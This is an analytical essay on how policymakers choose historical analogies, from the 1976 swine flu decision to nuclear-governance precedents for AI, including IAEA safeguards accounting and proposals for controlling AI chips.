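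The question mattered because the government faced two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished that year's batch, so they needed an order within about two weeks. The decision to vaccinate people could wait until much later. Sencer's memo combined the two into a single "go or no go" decision. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, later explained that the White House had seen no reason to decide twice.

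Sencer's staff argued against storing the vaccine because it takes two weeks to produce immunity, while flu can make people ill within days and cross the country by air. Neustadt and Fineberg think a second outbreak of a stated size could have triggered vaccination. Some sceptical state officials told them they could have vaccinated their populations within two months of the virus reappearing. That might still have been too slow, and the advisers should have worked through this disagreement.

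The experts also relied on a pattern without checking how the evidence for it had been gathered. Reuel Stallones, another adviser, reasoned that every time scientists had found a new strain, a pandemic had followed. But before 1976 scientists had mostly discovered new strains because there was a pandemic. If an unfamiliar virus had infected a few hundred people and then died out, probably nobody would have noticed. Neustadt and Fineberg report that earlier clusters of swine flu in people could have gone unrecorded. The known cases were therefore selected on the outcome, and Fort Dix may have been the first time anyone saw a new strain that didn't cause a pandemic.

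Another adviser, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, had warned in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, citing 1946, 1957 and 1968. Three dates give only two intervals, which is very little evidence for a cycle. An eleven-year cycle would also have put the next pandemic in 1979.

The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were much milder than that of 1918, and closer to 1976 in medical care, vaccine technology and travel. Comparing 1976 with them could have moderated officials' forecast, but officials drew on them mostly as a warning not to be late with the vaccine again, which made them more eager to act. In both years the vaccine had reached Americans too late, and in 1957 some of it had gone to the black market. One official warned Sencer how it would look if people died while vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

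Richard Neustadt later returned to the case with May in *Thinking in Time* (1986), which uses it to encourage officials to write down differences as well as similarities. Officials in 1976 could have listed the differences quickly. The virus had not spread beyond the base, the Victoria strain had displaced it there, and only one of the 13 soldiers with confirmed illness had died.

### Whether it was a reasonable bet

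Sencer lost his job in February 1977 but continued to defend the programme. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. The programme cost $137 million, and the possible cost of a pandemic was vastly greater. They add that in 1918 there was an outbreak at an army camp in April, but the disease did not become widespread until late summer, so a quiet spring in 1976 was not very reassuring. They also say that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 and that someone on Mathews's staff brought it up. That is hard to reconcile with the memo's list of facts, although the memo made no prediction about severity.

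Richard Krause, who ran the federal institute for infectious diseases and supported the programme, makes a similar defence in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006). Researchers later estimated that each person infected with the Fort Dix virus would have passed it to only 1.1 or 1.2 others, which suggests that it could not have caused a major epidemic. Nobody had that figure at the time. A few years later, critics accused Krause of responding too slowly to AIDS. An official blamed first for overreacting and then for reacting too slowly can fairly say that hindsight makes the right choice look easier than it was.

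A better test uses the odds people gave at the time. In *The Swine-Influenza Decision* (1976), Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet surveyed epidemiologists for their estimates and compared the costs and benefits of different programmes. With a 10% chance of an epidemic, and vaccine that cost 50 cents per person to buy and 50 cents to administer, offering it to everyone did not give the greatest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over was worth its cost if more than 59% of them accepted. Acceptance in the actual programme was well below that. Zhikharevich and Paul (2025), in *From jurisdiction to veridiction*, explain that earlier economic studies at the CDC were generally done to justify vaccination, whereas this one was done to find out what would have to be true for the policy to make sense.

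On this evidence, ordering the vaccine in March was a reasonable bet, because a 10% chance of even a moderate pandemic is serious and waiting would have removed the option of vaccinating in time. Starting vaccinations in October is much harder to defend. By then the southern hemisphere had gone through its winter, and surveillance had found only scattered cases among farmers in the American Midwest. But Ford had announced in March that the programme was for everyone, and the government had never said what evidence would change its mind.

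### What the records leave out

Historians can use archives to find out when a comparison first appeared, who raised it and who objected. Archives can also show that an analogy grew stronger without new facts, as the comparison to the 1918 flu did in the five days after the advisers met.

Memories are less reliable. Neustadt and Fineberg tried to collect at least three accounts of each meeting, and preferably five, but they began after the programme had failed. By then everyone knew there had been no epidemic, and advisers may have remembered being more doubtful than they were. The private odds are somewhat more reliable because some of the scientists had also given estimates anonymously to Schoenbaum's study in 1976.

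The selection of cases is a larger problem. Joseph Califano, the next health secretary, commissioned the swine flu study because the programme had gone wrong, and scholars have written so much about the Vietnam decisions because the war was a disaster. Khong reports that specialists have generally found that analogies lead policymakers astray. Specialists who mostly study disasters would find this even if analogies did no harm on average. Few historians would study a bad comparison that happened to produce a good result.

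One favourable case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. The comparison helped turn the president's advisers towards a naval blockade, and the crisis ended without war. Neustadt and May count it as a success, but it is a famous case, and nobody knows what an air strike would have led to.

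A fairer study would list decisions, including routine ones, before looking at how they turned out, and record which precedents officials used and whether they checked them. Because officials in a crisis nearly always have some precedent in mind, the study would probably have to compare careful uses of history with careless ones.

Nobody can yet do even the archival part of this for AI, because governments have not released the papers behind the proposals for an international agency. Støre compared the agency to the IAEA in public, but a public remark on its own is weak evidence of what persuaded him. Researchers can still study what advocates have published, including the reasons they give for choosing one case over another.

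## Surveys of the analogies in AI governance and the reasons given for them

People who propose a precedent for governing AI usually give a reason for choosing it, and several researchers have collected these reasons. The largest collection on a single precedent is Hatz's review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI.

Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language work that mentioned artificial intelligence alongside terms such as "IAEA" or "arms control", then followed up the reference lists. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory, but left out any that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

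These rules are sensible for a review of lessons, but a historian who studied the IAEA and concluded that it offers nothing to recommend for AI would probably not be among the 43. The review therefore shows how people use the analogy once they find it useful, but not how often people who study nuclear history find it useful.

### Which part of nuclear history

The works differ in which nuclear case they study. Some use the years after scientists discovered fission in 1938 to examine whether researchers can keep a dangerous discovery secret. Others take ideas about deterrence and arms races from the Cold War. Those that propose international institutions look at the IAEA and arms control treaties, while those about domestic regulation look at the safety rules for nuclear power stations.

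Someone who chooses nuclear technology as the source case must therefore still choose which part of its history to use. Someone who expects AI governance to fail can cite the Baruch Plan, and someone more hopeful can cite reactor safety. Hatz finds the works on domestic regulation quite optimistic, whereas most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. Early studies often concentrated on the 1940s, while more recent ones turn to the IAEA and the treaties that followed. Hatz suggests that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

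Authors tend to justify comparing AI with nuclear technology by citing general similarities. They say that both are dual-use, could transform society, came from scientific breakthroughs and matter to great powers. These features may have had little to do with how nuclear governance turned out, but the differences authors list involve features that probably did affect it. AI is software rather than a physical material, private companies lead its development, outsiders would struggle to monitor it, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. The main exception among the similarities is the comparison of advanced chips with fissile material, since a scarce input could explain why nuclear control worked.

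### Uses that need no close match

Hatz argues that such differences matter less than critics think, because people often use the nuclear case for purposes that don't require similarity. *analogy bank for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, helps to test this defence by distinguishing comparisons that only place two things in the same category from those whose conclusion depends on the resemblance. A use of nuclear history needs a well-chosen case if it is of the second kind.

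Borrowed concepts often don't depend on historical evidence. The Cold War theory of mutual assured destruction held that neither side would attack if the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Hatz reviews, adapt it into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on a state's AI infrastructure could deter it from trying to dominate other states with superintelligence. The phrase can name a possible situation without any support from the past. But the claim that the threat would deter anyone is a forecast, and if the evidence for it is that nuclear deterrence worked, the two situations have to be alike in the ways that made nuclear deterrence work.

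Stafford and colleagues are in a stronger position because their result follows from the assumptions of a model, and a reader can judge whether those assumptions are true of AI. Their model of a technology race combines the security fears of an arms race with features of a patent race. In the model, investment in safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

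Warnings depend more on the choice of case. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite tight security, and Ord argues from this that key ideas would leak from an AI project too, so developers should not put off safety research until just before they build powerful AI. His argument relies on one famous leak. Secrets that governments kept are less likely to become famous, so people who rely on well-known cases may overestimate how often secrecy fails, though leaks that nobody noticed would have the opposite effect. Ord's advice may still be right, since starting safety research early would do little harm compared with being wrong about secrecy.

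Others warn that a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI because the two technologies differ. This argument depends on a correct explanation of why the policy worked, though it doesn't require the cases to be alike. Anyone who says that inspection would fail because AI is intangible is assuming that inspection succeeded because uranium is tangible. Even if that assumption is correct, the difference may be a problem for only some inspection designs. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, thinks verification could be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips.

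Hatz's third use for analogies is to widen the range of options people take seriously. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy, and an official American report in 1946 proposed it in detail. One case, even an atypical one, is enough to show that serious people have considered such an idea. But Hatz also draws a broader lesson from these years, that transformative technologies can create brief periods when ambitious proposals become politically possible. The evidence for this is a single period, from 1944 to 1951, which ended without an agreement.

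The defence therefore works for analogies used to supply vocabulary, to build models that state their own assumptions, or to show that an idea is thinkable. It doesn't justify warnings based on a past failure, or the direct claim that an agency like the IAEA would succeed. Horowitz and Kahn object mainly to basing policy on the nuclear analogy, because AI is a general-purpose technology, and their criticism is compatible with most of what Hatz says.

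### Fifty-five descriptions of AI

*AI is Like…*, a wider survey of metaphors that Matthijs Maas wrote for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 descriptions of AI, including "brain", "black box", "alien" and "the new electricity". Maas sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what side effects it has. Only a handful name an earlier technology or period.

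Maas notes what each description might lead policymakers to emphasise. Those who compare AI to nuclear weapons are likely to think about races between states and the spread of dangerous systems, while those who compare it to electricity are likely to think about its use across the economy and its effects on inequality.

Maas describes five stages at which analogies can influence a technology's path. They can affect what inventors and investors pursue, which effects researchers study, which issues reach the political agenda, how officials see their options, and how legislators and courts treat the technology. Early debates about nanotechnology, for example, drew heavily on comparisons to asbestos and genetically modified organisms. For over a decade the US military treated "cyberspace" as a domain of war like land or sea, which supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command. In copyright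 lawsuits over AI image generators, plaintiffs have called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of artworks. Others compare them to an art inspector who only takes measurements, which would imply that training is lawful.

These examples make the influence plausible, but Maas collected them because the choice of metaphor seemed to have mattered. This is selection on the outcome again, so they can't show how often a metaphor makes no difference. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read "beast" were keener on law-and-order measures, but a majority of both groups favoured them. The influence of any single comparison may be hard to trace in American state legislatures, where *Regulating AI* (2026) found that many committee reports relied on inconsistent metaphors instead of precise definitions.

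LawAI's *International AI Institutions* is more useful for assembling a pool of candidate analogies. It covers seven models for an international AI body, with 35 common examples and 24 additional ones, and 49 proposals for AI institutions based on those models. An advocate of an IAEA for AI could start from these 59 examples instead of relying on memory.

One can compare each candidate analogy with AI on the same features. Climate change, like AI, requires cooperation between states that would each rather leave the costs to others, and very large companies have an interest in the result. But climate scientists agree much more closely about the danger than AI researchers do, and climate policy sets targets for the end of the century. Electricity, like AI, is useful to nearly every industry, and most firms buy it from large suppliers. But electricity is the same whichever station produces it,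 while AI models differ, and many governments regulate electricity grids as natural monopolies. Nuclear technology, like AI, has bottlenecks in its supply chain, and some of the scientists who developed it publicly regretted their work. But it began as a military project, and copying it has remained slow and difficult.

Comparisons like these make it harder to mistake one resemblance for a general match, though they still don't show which likenesses affected the outcome.

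### How RAND chose four cases

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and matches them to particular kinds of AI. Vermeer says he chose these cases mainly because influential people already propose applying their governance models to AI. He also wanted varied cases that would offer a wider range of lessons.

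The main reason suits a study that checks popular proposals, but it limits the cases to technologies that were already prominent in the debate. His evidence for it is also uneven. For the nuclear model, he cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. For the Internet, he cites a statement in favour of open AI development that, as he notes, doesn't mention the Internet. For genetic engineering, he cites calls to pause some AI research and draws the parallel with biology himself. He names nobody who wants to govern AI the way governments tried to govern encryption.

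Because Vermeer wanted variety, his four cases include failures that a list of successful treaties would omit. He considers the governance of nuclear technology and the Internet mostly successful, and that of encryption a cautionary tale. Genetic engineering had both a success, the pause of the 1970s, and a failure in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies.

The criteria are a bigger problem. Vermeer picked his four cases first, then compared the technologies on several characteristics that he says he chose because one or more of the cases share them. This excluded any characteristic that matters for AI but that none of the cases has. For example, many AI systems can pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Neither a reactor nor an encryption program does that, so autonomy is not among the criteria.

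The table below rearranges his comparison and adds the lesson he draws from each case.

| Technology | Safety or security risks | Dual-use | High barriers to development | Controllable physical assets | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | An international agency might work if states agree on the risks |
| Internet | No | Yes | Decreasing over time | Yes | Leave most governance to private standards groups |
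| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | Avoid controls that set security against economic interests |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes | Build agreement through trusted scientific bodies |

Choosing precedents for AI because they are dual-use technologies leaves three of the four, and their lessons conflict. Nuclear history suggests an international agency, the Internet suggests leaving governance to private groups, and encryption suggests that strict controls can backfire.

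Adding criteria shortens the list. Requiring serious risks removes the Internet, and requiring physical assets that governments can control removes encryption, leaving only nuclear technology. This apparent support for the nuclear model depends on a single doubtful entry.

Vermeer classifies genetic engineering as not dual-use, and adds in a footnote that this describes biotechnology policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference. He says both the threats and the technology have changed since then, so lessons from the case need care. But his account of genetic engineering runs to 2018 and beyond, and biologists can now use some of its techniques to make pathogens more dangerous. If he had classified it as dual-use, the shortlists would change as follows.

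| Criteria so far | Genetic engineering not dual-use | Genetic engineering dual-use |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | Nuclear, Internet, encryption | All four |
| Plus safety or security risks | Nuclear, encryption | Nuclear, encryption, genetic engineering |
| Plus controllable physical assets | Nuclear | Nuclear, genetic engineering |
| Plus high barriers to development | Nuclear | Nuclear |

With the changed entry, someone who stops at the third criterion has to choose between an international agency and voluntary agreement among scientists. Adding the fourth criterion would leave a single answer again, but only for someone who already believes that high barriers affect the outcome and that AI will continue to have them. Nuclear technology has a "yes" under every heading, so it would meet any combination of these criteria. This doesn't show that it resembles AI, because AI has no row in the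 table.

Vermeer leaves AI out because he thinks its characteristics will depend on how it develops, and he describes three scenarios instead. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that governments can control, parts of the nuclear model may be useful. If it poses little risk, the Internet is the better guide. If it is dangerous but easy to develop, governments should be wary of repeating the encryption controls, and something like the approach to genetic engineering may work better. Attaching a condition to each lesson is better than asking which technology AI resembles, because a reader who disagrees can dispute the condition.

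The last scenario doesn't follow from the table, however. Vermeer imagines a future in which people can build dangerous models on ordinary computers, so controlling the hardware may be impossible. Such an AI would match encryption on all four characteristics but genetic engineering on only two, since biologists work with cell cultures and patients that existing laws already cover. Vermeer seems to have chosen genetic engineering for its outcome, because agreement among scientists worked in the 1970s. He might have found better support in the encryption case. By his account, encryption policy went well at first, when officials consulted academics about the limits of government review, and went badly once that agreement collapsed.

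Vermeer also admits, in another footnote, that the characteristics of the first scenario could describe automated vehicles. These vehicles appear to meet every criterion that singled out nuclear technology, yet hardly anyone thinks they need an international inspectorate. If he had started from the criteria and searched for technologies that met them, he would have found at least two, governed in very different ways.

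### Stating the criteria first

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews international security agreements on dual-use technologies. It selects cases by one shared feature, but uses that feature to define a whole group rather than to pick a single analogy. It also describes a case of non-compliance for each agreement, so readers can learn how such agreements fail as well as how they operate. Because it covers only dual-use cases, it can't show whether dual use makes agreement harder.

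In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), Loke asked whether private groups had ever restrained themselves in ways relevant to AI. To qualify, academics or companies had to lead the effort with little government involvement, and the effort had to address harm to third parties and concern a technology. Loke found 20 leads through web searches, books and colleagues, spent an hour or two on each, and rated it 5, 3 or 1 on each criterion in a public spreadsheet.

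The ratings combine into a weighted average in which the harm criterion counts half as much as either of the others. An effort rated 5 for private leadership, 5 for technology and 1 for harm would get:

(2 × 5 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 4.2

An effort rated 3, 3 and 5 would get 3.4. With equal weights the two would tie at about 3.7, so the choice of weights can decide which cases make the shortlist. Loke also considered rating whether the parties' interests conflicted and how uncertain the risks were, but dropped both because an hour of research wasn't enough to judge them. The final criteria therefore depended partly on what was quick to assess, and conflicting interests could well affect whether self-restraint works.

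Seven efforts seemed similar enough to AI, and Loke dropped one for lack of information. The Asilomar conference and Leo Szilard's campaign to keep nuclear research from Germany, the two most successful of the remaining six, were already famous. But the list also includes an unsuccessful effort by nanotechnology companies, which someone looking for inspiring precedents would probably have missed. Loke found that efforts went better when the danger seemed real, and that support from journals or large customers helped.

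Loke presents these as factors that make self-governance more likely, but the evidence for that claim is weaker. Somebody attempted self-governance in all six cases, so they can't show what prompts people to try. Loke warns that the cases are few and that many come from biotechnology, but doesn't mention the lack of cases in which nobody tried.

An earlier attempt concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. In MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reported on past events that might show how leaders would cope with it. MIRI asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look into them and promised in advance to publish their whole email exchange. They listed six features that would make a case informative:

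1. The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has very little experience of it.
3. A good outcome requires difficult global coordination.
4. Preparing for it takes a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people worldwide.

The fifth feature is unusually well chosen because it bears directly on how leaders behave. MIRI used it to set aside climate change, whose harms fall mostly on poor people in poor countries rather than on policymakers. Leaders who neglect a danger to others might not neglect a danger to themselves. MIRI also rejected geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, because the risk was too small. Even the highest estimate of their cost, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008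 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion.

MIRI kept the financial crisis as a small reason for concern about how leaders would handle AGI, and judged the eradication of smallpox only somewhat relevant. The six features don't clearly justify treating them so differently. By MIRI's own account, the crisis was unexpected, but it wasn't new in kind, avoiding it required national rather than global coordination, and officials mainly risked their reputations. Smallpox was an ancient disease, so its arrival was no surprise. But nobody had eradicated a disease before, success depended on global coordination, and smallpox still killed about two million people a year in the 1960s. Smallpox has at least as many of the six features as the crisis. Keeping the crisis, a failure, while setting aside smallpox, a success, makes leaders look worse.

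MIRI called its research shallow, drew no confident conclusions, and named the response to ozone-depleting chemicals as a possible success that deserved more study. Its account of the financial crisis also relied on a single book. But MIRI published its criteria and its notes on each case, so readers can redo the count and disagree with the result, which they can't do with a speech that simply calls for an IAEA for AI.

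For most of their criteria, neither MIRI nor Loke checked whether the criterion had affected how the past cases turned out. Anyone who uses scarce material or mutual vulnerability as a criterion for the nuclear analogy would have to check its effect in the history of nuclear control, including the states that refused inspection and those that gave up their weapons.

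## The nuclear comparison examined

Many states started towards a nuclear bomb and stopped, and their histories can help show what inspection contributed. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian, reviews these cases, and on its account inspectors ended none of the programmes. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under heavy pressure from the United States, and Libya gave up its own under pressure from the United States and Britain. Israel bombed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland found the cost too high, Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built the bomb.

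The same record also supports a more favourable view of inspection. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons within a decade, and today nine do. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits a robust nonproliferation regime with keeping the number that low. The *Foreign Affairs* list also covers only states that started a programme. A government that never started one because it expected inspectors to catch it, or because inspectors had reassured it about a neighbour, leaves little evidence. Nobody knows how many such governments there were, so the case for inspection has to rest on how inspection works rather than on a count of the programmes it prevented.

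People who compare AI with nuclear technology usually point to four shared features: the risk of catastrophe, dual use, dependence on a scarce physical input, and rivalry between states. Each feature is relevant to a different part of nuclear history, where the outcome had a different cause.

### Catastrophic risk and the plans of 1946

Many people conclude from the danger of nuclear weapons that fear can lead rival governments to accept controls they would normally refuse. The best evidence comes from the years around Hiroshima, which *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines for lessons about AI.

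In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked consultants led by Oppenheimer for a plan. The consultants thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough. They proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every activity with a military use, leaving states only peaceful work such as power stations. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

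No other weapon faced proposals this intrusive in the 1940s, and the American government took the plan seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to fear of the bomb. But the war had also discredited ordinary politics, governments were already building new institutions, and the scientists ran an organised campaign.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, changed it before presenting it. The original relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, left much of the mining to private industry, and put a survey of Soviet resources at the start. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium and the state of its research,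 and that the plan asked it to reveal both before the Americans gave up anything. The Soviet counter-proposal was just as one-sided. It required the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months and kept the veto. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet secrets that Moscow thought vital to its survival. American officials wanted the bomb to defend Western Europe, and many expected to keep their monopoly for years. Stalin was already committed to a Soviet bomb, opposed foreign inspectors and does not seem to have feared an arms race. Fear of catastrophe helped turn a radical plan into official American policy,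 but it did not make either government willing to give up what the plan required.

A failure with this many causes can support almost any lesson. In the early 1970s, members of Congress hoped that *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study of why the plan failed, would help negotiators prepare for a second round of talks with Moscow on limiting long-range missiles. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that states resist giving up sovereignty and that AI agreements should make this easier for them. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), by the blogger Signore Galilei, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. All three may be sensible, but if several obstacles were each enough to defeat the plan, removing one would not have saved it. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the episode as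 a single observation and advise readers to learn more from how officials reasoned at each step than from how it ended.

Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI has had no Hiroshima. The *Foreign Affairs* essay in Minval makes this point, and Zaidi and Dafoe add that the risk of AI accidents is subtler and more dependent on theory than the danger of a bomb. But the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it is too simple to say the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age believed they could not stop it, and the first international nuclear agency took more than a decade to appear. If Hiroshima did not produce control, the lack of an AI equivalent is a weaker objection than it seems. For the same reason, people who expect a disaster to bring governments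 together over AI can't rely on nuclear history for support.

CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked out the sun. Scientists predicted it from models in the 1980s, and nobody has observed it. Someone who uses this comparison will think more about how governments respond to scientific forecasts and less about the politics of 1945.

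### Dual use and the bargain of 1957

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that states should have access to civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to use it for weapons. The plan, Atoms for Peace, led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The lesson for AI is that governments can share a technology's benefits in return for restraint.

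The bargain worked, to the extent that it did, because a few states had civilian nuclear technology that many others wanted and could not easily get. Dual use made inspection harder, since a civilian programme could hide a military one, but it also gave governments a reason to accept inspections. If the technology had been useful only for weapons, the suppliers would have had nothing to offer in return.

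Röhrlich warns against taking the speech at face value. Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks, draw public attention away from the military programme, and shape the new world order. The instruments that followed were the ones states would accept, even where stricter ones were available.

An AI treaty would have difficulty offering governments a reason to join, because they can get the technology without it. Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and that the most important use of nuclear technology is still the bomb, whereas AI is useful almost everywhere. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear technology had little proven economic value in the 1940s, while companies around the world already use AI.

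The essay in Minval describes an answer proposed by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Under an agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, only states with adequate domestic regulation could own powerful chips. This closely copies the 1957 bargain, with chips in place of reactors.

Open-weight models weaken the offer. In 2025 Horowitz and Kahn argued that if such models were good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states would have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only some months behind the strongest closed ones. A defender of Belfield's plan can reply that a government that downloads a model for free still needs a great many chips to run it for a whole economy, so access to chips would still be valuable. But the bargain would then control how much AI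 a state can use far more than which abilities it can obtain.

Dual use also makes it hard to tell peaceful uses from dangerous ones. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and visible infrastructure, while military and civilian AI systems often do identical things, so inspectors would need access to both a state's military secrets and its economic ones. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that a cartel of leading states and companies should make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware.

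Röhrlich disputes the nuclear half of this contrast. Most proliferation crises have been about where the line between peaceful and military use lies, and governments had to negotiate it. For example, most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3% to 5% uranium-235, while bombs typically use about 90%. The IAEA classes uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched, but the physics doesn't change abruptly at 20%. Negotiators could likewise draw a line for AI. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

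Even so, an inspector with the right instrument can measure a sample's enrichment, and highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses. The number of operations measures the size of a training run but is weak evidence of what the finished model is for. Röhrlich's history therefore answers the objection that AI has no natural line, but it does little to address Vaynman and Volpe's worry about secrets.

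### Counting uranium and counting chips

The IAEA's inspectors work mostly by accounting. The operator of a plant keeps a ledger of its nuclear material and periodically measures what is there, and the inspectors check the result:

unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors compare the amount of material unaccounted for with a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough to make one bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Between visits, they rely on cameras and seals.

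The method suits ordinary power stations, whose fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count. It works much less well at plants that process plutonium in liquid form. Suppose a plant handles 7,000 kg of plutonium a year and its accounts are uncertain by 1%, or 70 kg. Ten kilograms, more than enough for a bomb, could disappear without standing out in the accounts. If inspectors accept a 5% false alarm rate and want a 95% chance of noticing a theft, the theft would have to be about 3.3 times the uncertainty, or 230 kg. That is nearly 29 significant quantities. Balancing the books more often helps, as do the cameras.

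Accounting also covers only what a state declares. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large secret enrichment programme elsewhere. In 1997 the agency responded with a new agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. The accounting worked in North Korea, where inspectors' samples in 1992 contradicted the government's declaration of how much plutonium it had separated, but North Korea still built a bomb. Nuclear safeguards thus need a material that every bomb requires, a government that lets inspectors measure it, and other governments that will act on what the inspectors find.

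The history of uranium control is less reassuring than people who compare uranium with chips tend to assume. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union could not quickly exploit its poorer ore without a revolution in extraction techniques. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Ord concludes that low-grade ore is too abundant for anyone to have kept control of uranium in the long run. For a few years, two governments held most of a scarce input to a dual-use technology, and they still failed to keep the technology to themselves. Anyone who recommends controlling chips because of the nuclear precedent has to explain this failure as well as the later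 successes.

Enriched uranium stayed scarce because separating it took so much work. By Ord's account, separation took up about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States developed working gas centrifuges that were about 50 times more efficient than the wartime methods. Pakistan later enriched uranium with centrifuges based on designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had copied in the Netherlands. So the nuclear bottleneck also eased as methods improved and knowledge leaked, though this took decades.

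Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power suits regulation because outsiders can detect large amounts of it, suppliers can deny it to particular buyers, anyone can measure it, and very few companies make the best chips. Horowitz and Kahn accept that the supply is concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the most advanced chips using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia dominates design. But they deny that AI has an excludable input, meaning one that its owners can reliably keep from others. Smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale, Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up, and better algorithms can replace some of the hardware. They think export controls gain time, and that governments should decide how to use it.

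The defenders' best reply is that access to uranium could not be fully restricted either, and non-proliferation policy still had several decades to work. Someone who rejects chip controls because chips are an imperfect counterpart to uranium is comparing them with an idealised version of the nuclear record.

The remaining difference is how quickly the threshold goes out of date. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 11,600 chips running for 100 days if each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second. If better methods cut the work by two-thirds, about 3,900 chips would produce an equally capable model in the same time, and a rule with a threshold of 11,600 chips would not cover it. The IAEA has used the figure of 8 kg of plutonium for decades, but a chip inspectorate might have to revise its equivalent every year.

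Chips would be easier to count than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate objects, like fuel assemblies, and do not stick to the inside of pipes. But an inspector would learn less from finding a chip. The same chip can train a dangerous model one month and run a customer service chatbot the next, so inspectors would need to know how its owner used it.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches how verification might work between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access when the two didn't match. Baker, who reviewed three types of nuclear arms agreement, thinks verification for AI could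 be about as difficult as what nuclear inspectors have already managed if governments prepare early. They could, for example, develop ways to check hardware without revealing the owner's secrets.

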